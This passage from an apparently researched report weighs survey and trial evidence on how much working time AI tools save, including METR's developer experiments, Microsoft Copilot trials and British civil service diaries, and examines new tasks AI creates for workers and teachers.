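Part of that drop may come from differences between the surveys, such as "four hours or more" in one and "more than four" in the other. But the drop also fits the selection argument. If the people with the most to gain started using AI first, those who started in 2025 and 2026 would lower the average time saved per user, even while better tools helped the early users save more.

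The largest recent survey finds much bigger savings among a small group of workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,275 workers among the 38,375 American adults who took part in a Northeastern University survey in the summer of 2026. Of these workers, 45% used AI for work at least monthly, and 33% of all workers said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

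Those answers imply a larger total than the other surveys do. If 9% of workers save at least eight hours a week and another 24% save at least one, the average saving across all workers is at least 2.4% of a 40-hour week. The true average would be higher, because this calculation assumes everyone saved the minimum for their group.

| Survey | When | Average over users | Average over all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
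| Humlum and Vestergaard, 11 Danish occupations | Late 2024 | 3% of those who had ever used a chatbot for work; roughly 5% of weekly users' hours | A little under 2% |
| Bick and colleagues, United States | Late 2024 | 5.4% for the previous week's users | 1.4% |
| The same survey | Second quarter of 2026 | Between 5% and 6% | 2.2% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March 2026 | About 5% for the previous week's users | Just under 2% |
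| Lazer and colleagues, United States | Summer 2026 | Not calculated here | At least 2.4% |

The Northeastern and Census Bureau results are hard to reconcile for the workers who saved the most time. By the Census Bureau's figures, only about 6% of all workers saved more than four hours a week in March. A few months later, 9% of the workers in the Northeastern survey said they saved at least eight hours. AI tools improved over those months, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Lazer and colleagues used a non-random online sample, then adjusted it to match the population on characteristics such as age and education. People who take online surveys may well use AI more than others with the same education, and the adjustment would not correct for that.

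Savings were very uneven in the two surveys, as in the Danish one. In the Northeastern survey, 74% of workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care and 20% in hospitality. These are percentages of all workers in each industry, including those who never use AI.

Lazer and colleagues' findings on training seem to contradict Humlum and Vestergaard's. Among AI users, 83% of those with formal training from their employer saved an hour a week or more, compared with 67% of those without. But this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups. Employers that pay for training are probably also more likely to encourage AI use, and more of them may be in industries where AI saves the most time. In Denmark too, users whose employers took all three measures were more likely to have saved time than users whose employers took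 none. Training was associated with smaller benefits only when employers provided it without the other two measures.

Humlum and Vestergaard counted a daily user in the top band as saving 90 minutes a day, or 7.5 hours in a five-day week, so nobody could be recorded as saving eight hours a week. This limit probably had little effect on accuracy in late 2024, when only 16% of users reported saving over an hour even on the days when they used a chatbot. Anyone repeating the survey now would need to offer more answer choices above an hour.

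## Can workers judge how much time AI saves them?

Even with better answer options, an office clerk would have to estimate how much time a chatbot saved her by comparing her day with an imagined one without it. Other surveys produced estimates similar to those of Humlum and Vestergaard, but all of them would be too high if people generally overestimate how much time AI saves them. To find out, researchers have to time similar work done with and without AI.

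### Programmers who thought they were faster

In the best-known test, workers misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and help to improve. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and completed 246 of them, at about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI.

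When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and versions of Claude from early 2025. They were free to ignore the AI if they didn't expect it to help, so being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down.

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

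The programmers timed each task themselves, and METR had screen recordings to compare with their entries. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is what the Danish survey asked workers to estimate.

Their estimate hardly changed between the start and the end of the trial, so they may have been reporting what they expected of AI more than what they had experienced. Experts who had only read a description of the trial expected even larger savings, with economists predicting a 39% cut in time and machine-learning specialists 38%.

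In the recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting for replies, checking them, and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and an easy two hours may feel shorter than a hard hour and a half. Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence for this.

The slowdown probably doesn't carry over to most of the Danish occupations. These programmers knew their code extremely well, their projects averaged over a million lines, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. A marketing assistant who asks ChatGPT for ten slogans is doing very different work. But she has no better way of knowing how long the slogans would have taken her without it, and there is no screen recording to check her estimate against.

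### Later measurements with AI agents

By late 2025, many programmers were using agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own. METR had begun a second trial that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the slowdown had gone:

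| Trial | Programmers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, original programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates are probably too low because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. A growing share of programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

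The 2025 slowdown no longer describes how AI affects programmers' speed. METR believes programmers were faster with AI by early 2026, though it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

The second trial gives less information about whether programmers had become better judges. Some reported very large gains, and METR still treats such reports as unreliable. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted would be much shorter with AI. The programmers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, which is easier than judging how much.

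With agents, even the time spent on a task is hard to define. If a programmer sets an agent to work and answers e-mail until it finishes, it is unclear whether that time counts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a small-scale test with a different design. METR gave everyone the same task, making a program for training an AI model run faster, and counted only hours of active human work. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models. Those using the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in eight with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

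Everyone in that test used AI, so it doesn't measure the total time AI saves. But it suggests that estimates from late 2024, even if they were accurate then, may be a poor guide to current tools, at least for programming.

Another approach is to have AI models estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR tried this on 5,305 records of METR staff using the programming agent Claude Code, to put an upper limit on the gain. Epoch AI, a research group, then adapted her method to changes in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days on which someone contributed, the estimate was more than 24 hours.

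This avoids asking the person who did the work, but it still relies on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. It can also exaggerate the time saved, because people might not have made some of those changes without AI.

### A Copilot trial with software logs

Only about a tenth of the Danish respondents are software developers. A trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams, is more relevant to the office workers who make up much of the rest. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 employees at 66 large firms, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive Copilot. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft, but the study measured time from software logs, so the result does not depend on anyone's impression.

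Before the trial, the average employee spent 11.7 hours a week on e-mail. Over the next six months, employees with Copilot spent 1.3 hours a week less on it than those without. That average includes many people who rarely used Copilot. For those who used it in at least half the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a drop of 3.6 hours, or 31%. That estimate may be too high because they attribute the entire difference between the two groups to regular users, and occasional users may have saved some time too.

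Time spent in meetings and in Word did not change measurably, though people used Copilot most in Teams, the program for video meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, suggests that people may move more of their work into meetings, instead of shortening them, because meetings are more useful when Copilot takes the notes.

The 1.3 hours are about 3% of a 40-hour week, close to the Danish average. The match is partly a coincidence, since the 1.3 hours cover only e-mail and the Danish figure covers all uses of chatbots. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that office workers merely imagine that AI saves them time.

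The logs can overstate time spent on e-mail because they count gaps of less than 15 minutes between e-mails as e-mail time. Someone who works on a budget all morning but checks her inbox every ten minutes would appear to spend the whole morning on e-mail. Copilot users dealt with their e-mail in fewer sessions, so some of the 1.3-hour drop may reflect other work that the logs had previously counted as e-mail. Outlook logs also can't show whether people finished their work sooner.

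### What British civil servants reported

The UK government tested the same product on a larger scale, but relied mainly on what staff said. It gave licences to 20,000 employees in 12 organisations for its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. Horton reported in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) that these employees estimated they saved 26 minutes a day. That is 5.4% of an eight-hour day, nearly twice the Danish average.

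The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the 12, surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group for *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). It estimated a lower time saving of 19 minutes a day, according to Markson (2026) in *Copilot trial*. A comparison group helps, but the answers from both groups still depend on people's memory of how they spent their time.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows in more detail what goes into such estimates. The department gave out 1,000 licences for October to December 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. It analysed 300 diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. For each use, people wrote down how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they had used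 the result and whether they would have done the task at all without it.

Accounting for the last two answers cuts the average saving per use from about 63 minutes to about 27, with each kind of task weighted by how often people did it. Someone might report saving an hour and a half on a picture that she then threw away, or that she would never have made by hand. The department counted the time spent in both cases as a loss. Unused results account for roughly ten minutes of the drop, and tasks that people did only because they had Copilot account for the other 25 or so.

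That second adjustment is harsh, since it treats an hour spent on an extra briefing as wasted even if the briefing was useful. METR (2026) discusses the same difficulty in its May survey of AI use, where the typical participant said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon. It would have taken far longer by hand, but it isn't very important to her project. METR expects people who think about speed to overstate the gain in value for this reason. The true saving in the British diaries is presumably between 27 minutes and the 53 minutes that remain after adjusting only for unused results.

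The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. It had an analyst mark the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Average saving per use in the diaries, before adjustment | After adjustment | Timed task with Copilot | Timed task without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 96 min | 48 min | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
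| Writing e-mails | 12 min | 12 min | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Making slides | 48 min | 0 min | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Analysing data | 120 min | 36 min | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |

The e-mail figures are hard to reconcile. In the diaries, people said Copilot saved about 12 minutes per use, but in the timed sessions the task took less than eight minutes with or without Copilot, and Copilot users finished 13 seconds sooner. Perhaps people used Copilot mainly for their most awkward e-mails. For data analysis, one of the two measures showed Copilot saving time and the other showed it adding time.

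Producing summaries was much faster with Copilot, and the analyst also rated them as more accurate. Making slides was faster too, but the slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. Correcting them might well take a colleague the eight minutes that Copilot had saved.

With 11 people spread over four tasks, one slow reader could change any of these results, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. It also says that measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected limited data, so it can't rule out a gain.

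### From one task to a whole job

The early experiments that made chatbots look promising measured single tasks or narrow jobs. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's 2023 experiment was on writing, and Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support. Both found large gains, especially for people with less experience. In another 2023 experiment, which Becker and colleagues cite, programmers built a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Such programs probably appear many times in the text AI models learn from, and few programmers spend much of their working time writing them.

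A chatbot can save a lot of time on one task but little on the whole job. Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them writing letters, and a chatbot halves the time a letter takes. If she used it for every letter, she would save five hours, or 12.5% of her week. If it suits only half of her letters, because the rest need details she would have to type in anyway, she saves 2.5 hours. If she remembers to use it for only half of those, she saves 1.25 hours, or about 3% of her week. Researchers who timed only the letters she wrote with the chatbot would still correctly measure a 50% saving.

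How much more she gets done also depends on what she does with the freed time. In a note on researchers' productivity from July, METR (2026) uses a standard formula from economics for this:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the person's total output compared with before, β is the share of time the task took before AI, and g is how many times faster the task has become. σ measures how easily more of that task can make up for less of everything else. METR wrote the formula for coding and other research work, but it applies equally to letters.

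For the clerk who uses a chatbot for every letter, β is 0.25 and g is 2. If σ is 0, each letter needs a fixed amount of other work, such as looking up the customer's file, and her output rises by 14%. If σ is 2, she can usefully spend more of her time writing letters, and her output rises by 25%. METR doesn't know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tries a range, and nobody has measured σ for Danish clerks either.

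The gain can shrink further if colleagues have to spend more time on the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at coding, but software output did not rise as much. With agents, the bottleneck was review, as colleagues took longer to check the code, made more comments and sent a larger share back for changes. A programmer in one of these firms could truthfully report saving an hour even if a colleague spent part of that time on extra review.

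The 3% time saving in the Danish study is already a share of all working hours, so it doesn't need to be reduced again to account for this dilution. It doesn't include the time colleagues spend checking the results.

### Is the Danish figure too high or too low?

The Danish study's estimate of the time saved is more likely to be too high than too low for late 2024. METR's first trial shows that experienced people can badly misjudge what AI does for them, and the British diaries show how much of a reported saving can come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. Humlum and Vestergaard did not subtract the time that new tasks took. Colleagues' extra checking would lower the true figure further.

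Workers can also underestimate the time they save. About a quarter of the Danish users reported no time saving, and some of them may have saved a few minutes without noticing. This can't matter much, because even if all of them had saved seven or eight minutes every day with a chatbot, the average saving across users would rise by less than half a percentage point. The 3% also leaves out improvements in quality, which may be a bigger omission.

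The studies disagree too much to provide a single number for correcting the 3%. The British adjustments cut the average saving per use by more than half, which would turn 3% into about 1.3%. But they didn't change the saving for e-mails, and they turned the saving for pictures into a loss. METR's first trial would imply that the Danes lost time, which is hard to believe of people who mostly used AI to write letters and look for ideas, and the Copilot logs point towards a real saving. Workers also answered different questions in each study. METR's programmers gave a percentage for a whole set of tasks, British civil servants timed individual uses, and Danish workers picked one of three bands for a typical day, so the errors in their answers may differ in size. Pay records don't show how much time workers saved, because faster work need not raise pay.

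METR's early trial is most relevant to the Danish software developers, who reported saving 5.6% of their hours. If they were as mistaken as METR's programmers and had really saved nothing, the average across the 11 occupations would fall only from 3.0% to 2.5%. It would be close to zero only if marketing staff, HR professionals, lawyers and clerks were all just as wrong, and no study has tested that.

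## What new work did AI create, and who does it?

Chatbots also gave some of the Danish workers more to do. Humlum and Vestergaard asked all respondents, including those who had never used a chatbot at work, "Do you find that AI chatbots have increased your workload?" People could answer "no", or say that they had more of the same tasks, new types of tasks, or both. Those who reported new types of tasks could describe them in a text box.

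The question is about the amount of work, so it may miss new tasks that replaced old ones. If a lawyer now checks AI summaries of court rulings instead of writing her own, she has a new task but perhaps no more work than before, so she could reasonably answer "no".

### How many people had new tasks?

Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% reported extra work. About 5% of everyone in this group had more of the same tasks, 8% had new ones, and a few had both. New tasks were more common where employers had promoted chatbots. The estimates in the table use the same method as those for time savings.

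| What the employer did | Users with new tasks | Non-users with new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Encouraged use only | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Provided a chatbot only | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Gave training only | 15.8% | 7.7% |
| Encouraged use and provided a chatbot | 14.7% | 7.0% |
| Encouraged use and gave training | 16.2% | 7.7% |
| Provided a chatbot and gave training | 13.3% | 6.8% |
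| All three | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Humlum and Vestergaard write that the share of users with new tasks rises to roughly 17% in workplaces with active initiatives (18% in another passage). That fits employers that took all three measures, but it is too high for those that only encouraged chatbot use or only provided a chatbot. Only one worker in eight had an employer that took all three.

In their summary for general readers, Humlum and Vestergaard write that one in five users in supportive workplaces takes on entirely new AI tasks. This goes a bit further than the table, because it rounds up the highest figure, which also includes new tasks that have no direct connection with AI.

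The first version of the study gave a much lower number, 8.4%, because it was a share of all workers. In that version, Humlum and Vestergaard also reported that 17% of users had added workload: 4.4% had more of the same tasks, 10.9% had new tasks, and 1.7% had both. So 12.6% of users had new tasks. Users were about 60% of the sample, so this group was 7.5% of all workers. Adding the few non-users with new tasks gives around 9%, close to the published 8.4%.

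### What were the new tasks?

If 8.4% of the sample had new tasks, at most about 2,100 people described theirs. Two coders divided the answers and sorted them into categories. Each then checked a random sample of the other's work, and they agreed almost completely. This is reassuring, but agreement is easier when the checker can see the original label, and Humlum and Vestergaard don't say whether the coders could.

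Some of the new tasks were not directly related to AI, and the study's coders put them in a separate "non-AI" category. People mentioned meeting customers, taking over tasks they now had time for, and handling the more complex cases that AI couldn't solve. These tasks were new to the person doing them but already existed in the profession.

The share of new tasks that involved AI ranged from 53% to 91%, depending on the occupation. Judging by the order of occupations in Humlum and Vestergaard's chart, customer support had the lowest share and teaching the highest. Customer support's low share would make sense if chatbots were answering customers' simple questions and staff were handling the difficult ones.

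The coders sorted the AI-related tasks into six categories, which form three groups:

| Group | Share of AI-related new tasks | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | About 42% | Getting ideas from AI; writing first drafts with it; using it to find patterns or key points in data and documents |
| Checking and compliance | 35% | Correcting what AI produces; making sure that its use follows the law, ethical standards and the organisation's rules |
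| Fitting AI into workflows | 26% | One category, which includes designing prompts, setting up AI tools and adjusting them |

The last category, which Humlum and Vestergaard call "AI Integration", is the largest of the six.

The three shares add up to 103%, which is more than rounding alone could explain. Some tasks may have been counted twice, since Humlum and Vestergaard list one of the lawyers' tasks, writing an organisation's AI policy, under both compliance and integration.

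Like the average time saving, the shares seem to weight every occupation equally. If the 325 journalists were as likely as other workers to have new tasks, about 30 of them filled in the text box, so two or three people could noticeably change the mix for their occupation.

Humlum and Vestergaard give examples from every occupation. These are descriptions of groups of similar answers, and six occupations have examples of all three kinds of work:

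| Occupation | Producing content | Checking and compliance | Fitting AI into workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Drafting replies to common questions | Checking the accuracy and tone of suggested replies | Training the company's chatbot on questions that staff have resolved |
| HR | Drafting job advertisements | Checking AI assessments of candidates for bias | Setting up AI to screen CVs and schedule interviews |
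| IT support | Writing troubleshooting guides | Making sure that a fix suggested by AI is safe | Connecting AI assistants to the support system |
| Law | Drafting contracts | Protecting confidential information | Writing the organisation's policy on AI |
| Software development | Generating code and documentation | Testing AI-written code for errors and security flaws | Giving a coding assistant feedback and examples from the project |
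| Teaching | Developing lesson plans | Detecting homework written by AI | Changing exams and assignments to allow for AI |

The mix of new tasks varies by occupation. In the first version of the study, integration made up 15% to 40% of them, with the highest shares in IT support and software development, where colleagues would go for help getting a new tool working. Compliance work was prominent in teaching and law. Office clerks also had some, such as making sure nobody gave confidential information to an AI tool.

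### Is drafting with a chatbot new work?

Much of the first column describes work that people did long before chatbots. Marketing staff already wrote product descriptions, and lawyers already drafted contracts. If they now start from an AI draft, it is at least debatable whether this is a new task or an old one done with a new tool.

Humlum and Vestergaard connect the finding to a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which a new technology affects demand for workers in three ways. It takes over some tasks that people used to do, which lowers demand. It creates other tasks for people, which raises demand. It also makes production cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more staff. Demand for workers rises only if the second and third effects together outweigh the first.

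In this theory, a chatbot that writes a first draft in place of a marketing assistant has taken over part of her work, so calling this a new task would count a loss of human work as a gain. When Humlum and Vestergaard explain the theory in their appendix, they give overseeing and integrating AI output as examples of new human tasks, and they don't mention drafting.

On the other hand, the respondents chose "new types" of tasks when they could have chosen more of the same. Some may be writing things they never wrote before. A programmer who used to skip the documentation might now write it because a chatbot makes it quick, and a clerk might now write the newsletter that her office once paid an agency for. The British civil servants who kept diaries of their Copilot use also reported doing tasks they wouldn't have done without it. The Danish questionnaire had no question about whether people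 had previously done their new tasks by hand, so it isn't possible to separate the two cases.

A stricter count includes only work that would hardly exist without AI. If each of the 12.6% of users with new tasks had just one, between 53% and 91% of them had a task that involved AI. Leaving out content production removes about 42% of those. That leaves very roughly 4% to 7% of all users, whose new work is checking AI output, dealing with compliance or fitting AI into the way their workplace operates.

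Some of the new work may also be temporary. Humlum and Vestergaard think the large share of integration work probably reflects an early phase, in which firms are still working out how to use chatbots. For example, once a company has written an AI policy, it only has to update it. If integration work disappeared, only about 2% to 4% of users would have new tasks of the stricter kind.

This count may be too strict for customer support. Someone who used to answer both easy and hard questions, and now gets only the hard ones, has a different job because of AI even if she never uses a chatbot. By late 2024, AI seems to have changed the tasks of about one user in eight and given perhaps one in 20 a kind of work that didn't exist before.

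### New work for people who don't use AI

Four percent of people who had never used a chatbot for work also reported that chatbots had added to their workload. In the paper's first version, the figure was 5%, and almost all of the added work was new kinds of tasks. Non-users had little reason to report more of the same work, since they had no tool to help them do it faster.

Among teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, 10% reported added workload, compared with 4% of all non-users. Most of this work came from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. Teachers made up about 24% of the survey's respondents, and probably a larger share of the non-users, because few schools encouraged chatbots. If the 4% is a plain average over respondents, teachers were more than half of the non-users with added work. Few non-users outside schools reported extra work.

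It is less clear what this work was in the other occupations. Non-users more often had new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, and a compliance officer or manager may well have to write rules for a tool she doesn't use. The drop to 2.0% where employers took all three measures probably means little. Only 7% of workers in those workplaces were non-users, or roughly 200 people in the sample, so the margin of error is wide.

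The paper's finding about non-users shows that a good deal of the extra work for teachers falls on those who don't use chatbots, and so have no time saving to offset it. The summary for general readers misleadingly says that teachers use chatbots to detect AI-written homework, which the paper doesn't say.

### How do teachers deal with AI-written homework?

The Danish answers are from late 2024, and pupils' use of AI has since become very common. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, also reports that only three in ten schools have rules for it. Where a school has no rules, each teacher has to decide what counts as cheating and explain it to pupils and parents.

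Homework used to be evidence of what a pupil had understood. An article in both Stuff (2026) and the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) gives the example of a paragraph about the theme of a short story. A teacher could once tell from it whether the pupil had read the story and thought about it, but a polished paragraph may now show only that the pupil typed the question into a chatbot.

Many teachers use software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The same article cites a 2025 national survey of American public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, in which 43% regularly used these detectors and another 27% had tried them. But the detectors make many mistakes. In a study of 14 of them, about 20% of AI-written texts passed as human, rising to 52% when someone had edited the text by hand and 71% when software had paraphrased it.

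Suppose a teacher collects 100 essays and AI wrote 30 of them. At those rates, a detector would miss about six if the pupils handed in the chatbot's text unchanged, 16 if they edited it, and 21 if they ran it through a paraphrasing tool.

Wrongly accusing a pupil is arguably worse than missing a cheat. The least accurate detectors in the study flagged up to half of human-written texts as AI. Other researchers found that detectors wrongly flagged 61% of texts by non-native English speakers. These figures may not apply to essays in Danish, but a teacher would still be unwise to punish a pupil based on a detector alone. She has to compare the essay with the pupil's earlier work or ask the pupil to explain it, which takes much longer than running the software.

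Some teachers have changed the assignments instead. A California teacher named Naber told Michigan Public (*Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, 2026) that her pupils now do all lab work in class, in front of her, and that homework counts for far less in their grades. She also stopped giving extra credit for beach clean-ups after her son showed her how easily AI could fake the photos pupils sent as proof. Education Week (2025) also reported that some American teachers were moving assessment from homework into the classroom.

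If that continues, teachers may spend less time detecting AI and more time redesigning courses, which the Danish teachers also listed among their new tasks. But AI is only one reason for setting less homework. In a survey reported by Education Week (2026), 47% of respondents who said that the amount of homework had fallen said that students refused to do it, the most common reason given. Another 29% said that students' use of technology such as AI made homework less valuable.

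British teachers have the same problem. In June 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers for BETT, a trade show for educational technology. Kenney reported in Schools Week that most secondary teachers thought they had marked work written by AI. One teacher in ten said using AI had increased their workload, while half said it had reduced it.

The British question was about teachers' own use of AI, so it may leave out the work that pupils' use creates. A heavier workload also doesn't always mean a longer day. According to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, only 4% of the teachers who used AI said they worked more hours because of it. Similarly, people in the Danish study who reported an increased workload may be doing more in the same hours.

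### Why does training go with new tasks?

Of the three ways Danish employers promoted chatbots, training was most strongly associated with new tasks. Training alone was associated with an increase of 7.8 percentage points in the share of users who had new tasks (95% confidence interval of about 4.7 to 10.9 points), compared with 3.9 points for encouragement alone and 2.7 points for a workplace chatbot alone.

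Trained workers reported especially many new tasks in ethics and compliance. Where employers only encouraged chatbot use, a larger share of the new tasks consisted of getting ideas and drafting text, which may not be new work.

Training could create compliance work directly. For example, a bank clerk might learn on a course that she must remove customers' names before using a chatbot and check every figure afterwards, which gives her two new tasks. This would also fit the finding that training without encouragement was associated with smaller time savings.

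But the new tasks may equally have come before the training. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers may design courses to help people handle responsibilities that chatbots have already created. If a law firm asked a lawyer to write its AI policy, it would probably send her on a course, and she would then appear in the data as a trained worker with a compliance task. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about training and new tasks in the same questionnaire, so they can't tell which came first.

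A third possibility is that the training and the new tasks have the same cause. A hospital or bank that handles sensitive data has good reason to train its staff and to give them rules to follow and outputs to check. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people within the same occupation, but this removes only part of the problem, because a lawyer at a bank and a lawyer at a small estate agency may face quite different risks. Trained workers may also be more likely to recognise checking as a separate task and report it.

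People with both training and a workplace chatbot were slightly less likely to have new tasks than people with training alone (13.3% compared with 15.8%). If training simply added tasks, one might expect the opposite. The margins of error are too wide to conclude much from this difference, but it doesn't support a simple causal explanation.

The evidence is somewhat better for encouragement, which was associated with a 4.6 percentage point increase in new tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard ran the same two checks as for time savings. The increase fell only to 4.0 points when they adjusted for differences between firms and between workers' tasks, and it rose to 10.7 points when they used colleagues' answers. This makes it less likely that people with new AI tasks were just quicker to notice their employer's enthusiasm, but it doesn't rule out that employers encourage chatbots most where there is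 already AI work to do. Humlum and Vestergaard did not publish the same checks for training.

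## Did the new work use up the time saved?

The Danish study can't show whether new work used up the time saved, because the survey had no question about how long the new tasks took. That is unlikely in most occupations, since everyone with new tasks would have had to spend at least seven hours a week on them to cancel the reported average saving of 3%. Teachers may be an exception, because they saved so little time that a modest amount of new work could outweigh it.

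Some reports on the first version were much more definite. Tech.co's *Study* said that new tasks were "offsetting any time that had been saved", and cited the 8.4% of workers who had such tasks. But that percentage doesn't measure how much time the tasks took. Someone who spends ten minutes a month updating a list of useful prompts is counted the same as someone who spends every Friday rewriting exams.

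The survey's workload question also didn't let people report a reduced workload. A clerk whose workload had fallen by a third would have had to give the same answer as one whose workload hadn't changed. The answers therefore show that some people had more to do, but not whether the total workload of users rose.

It is also unclear how much of the new work people had already subtracted when they estimated the time they saved. A lawyer estimating how much time ChatGPT saved her on a contract may well have subtracted the 20 minutes she spent checking it. If she also listed checking as a new task, subtracting it again would count those 20 minutes twice. She is less likely to have subtracted an afternoon spent writing her firm's AI policy.

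### What do people do with the time they save?

Humlum and Vestergaard write that 85% of the users who saved time moved it to other job tasks. The survey question began "If AI chatbots save time on a task, do you expect to", followed by four options, so the answers are expectations about a hypothetical case. Everyone surveyed got the question, including people who had never used a chatbot, which probably explains the wording. The published figures cover only users who had reported saving time, so they had some experience to base their answers on.

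| Occupation | Spend more time on other tasks | Complete more of the same tasks | Take more breaks | Take more leisure time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR professionals | 89.9% | 21.9% | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| Financial advisers | 86.9% | 30.4% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Marketing professionals | 85.8% | 33.7% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| Teachers | 84.5% | 15.2% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Software developers | 83.7% | 36.8% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
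| Customer support specialists | 77.6% | 37.1% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| All 11 occupations | 84.7% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

People could choose several answers, so the shares in the bottom row add up to 127%. Teachers were the least likely to expect to do more of the same. A teacher who plans a lesson faster doesn't get another one to plan, while a customer support worker usually has another customer waiting.

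"Other tasks" can include both work that AI created and work that it didn't. An HR officer who drafts a job advertisement in half the time might use the extra time to phone a candidate or to check whether the company's AI has sorted the applications fairly. She would answer "other tasks" in either case, though only the checking exists because of AI. The 85% figure therefore can't show that AI's new work used up the time saved.

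The options also left out using the saved time to do the same task more carefully. About half of users said that chatbots had improved the quality of their work, and some of them may have spent the time this way.

Press reports changed the figure further. In *Study looking at AI chatbots in 7,000 workplaces finds ‘no significant impact’*, published in Fortune, Ivanova (2025) wrote that workers put more than 80% of their saved time into other tasks, but the figure was a share of people, not of time. Futurism kept the share of people but reported that these workers had used the time for more work, when they had only said what they expected to do.

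Employees may also have underreported spending the saved time on breaks, which few would want to admit in an official survey. Humlum told Ivanova that workers were "not exactly knocking on the boss's door" for more work. In workplaces that don't encourage AI, he said, employees have little room to tell a manager that it has freed up their time. Some of the saved time may have gone into working at a more comfortable pace.

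In a later American poll, 26% of AI users put the time they saved into extra work, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*. The poll covered 1,068 full-time workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026, and Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid for it. The question and the population were both different, so the poll doesn't show that the Danish figure of 85% should have been 26%. But the size of the gap is a reason not to treat the 85% as a measurement of behaviour.

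### How long would the new tasks have to take?

Humlum and Vestergaard don't calculate how much new work would cancel the savings, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If users save an average of 3% of a 40-hour week, 100 users save 120 hours a week, equal to three full-time jobs. The new tasks would have to take up the same 120 hours to cancel the savings.

In workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17 users in 100 had new tasks. Each of them would have to spend about seven hours a week on those tasks, or 18% of their time. In workplaces that did nothing, only eight in 100 had new tasks, and each would need 15 hours a week. In general:

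h = 40 × s / p

Here h is the number of hours a week that each person with new tasks would have to spend on them, s is the average saving across all users, and p is the share of users with new tasks. The table shows h for several values of s and p. The 12.6% in the middle column is the share of all users who had new tasks in the first version of the study.

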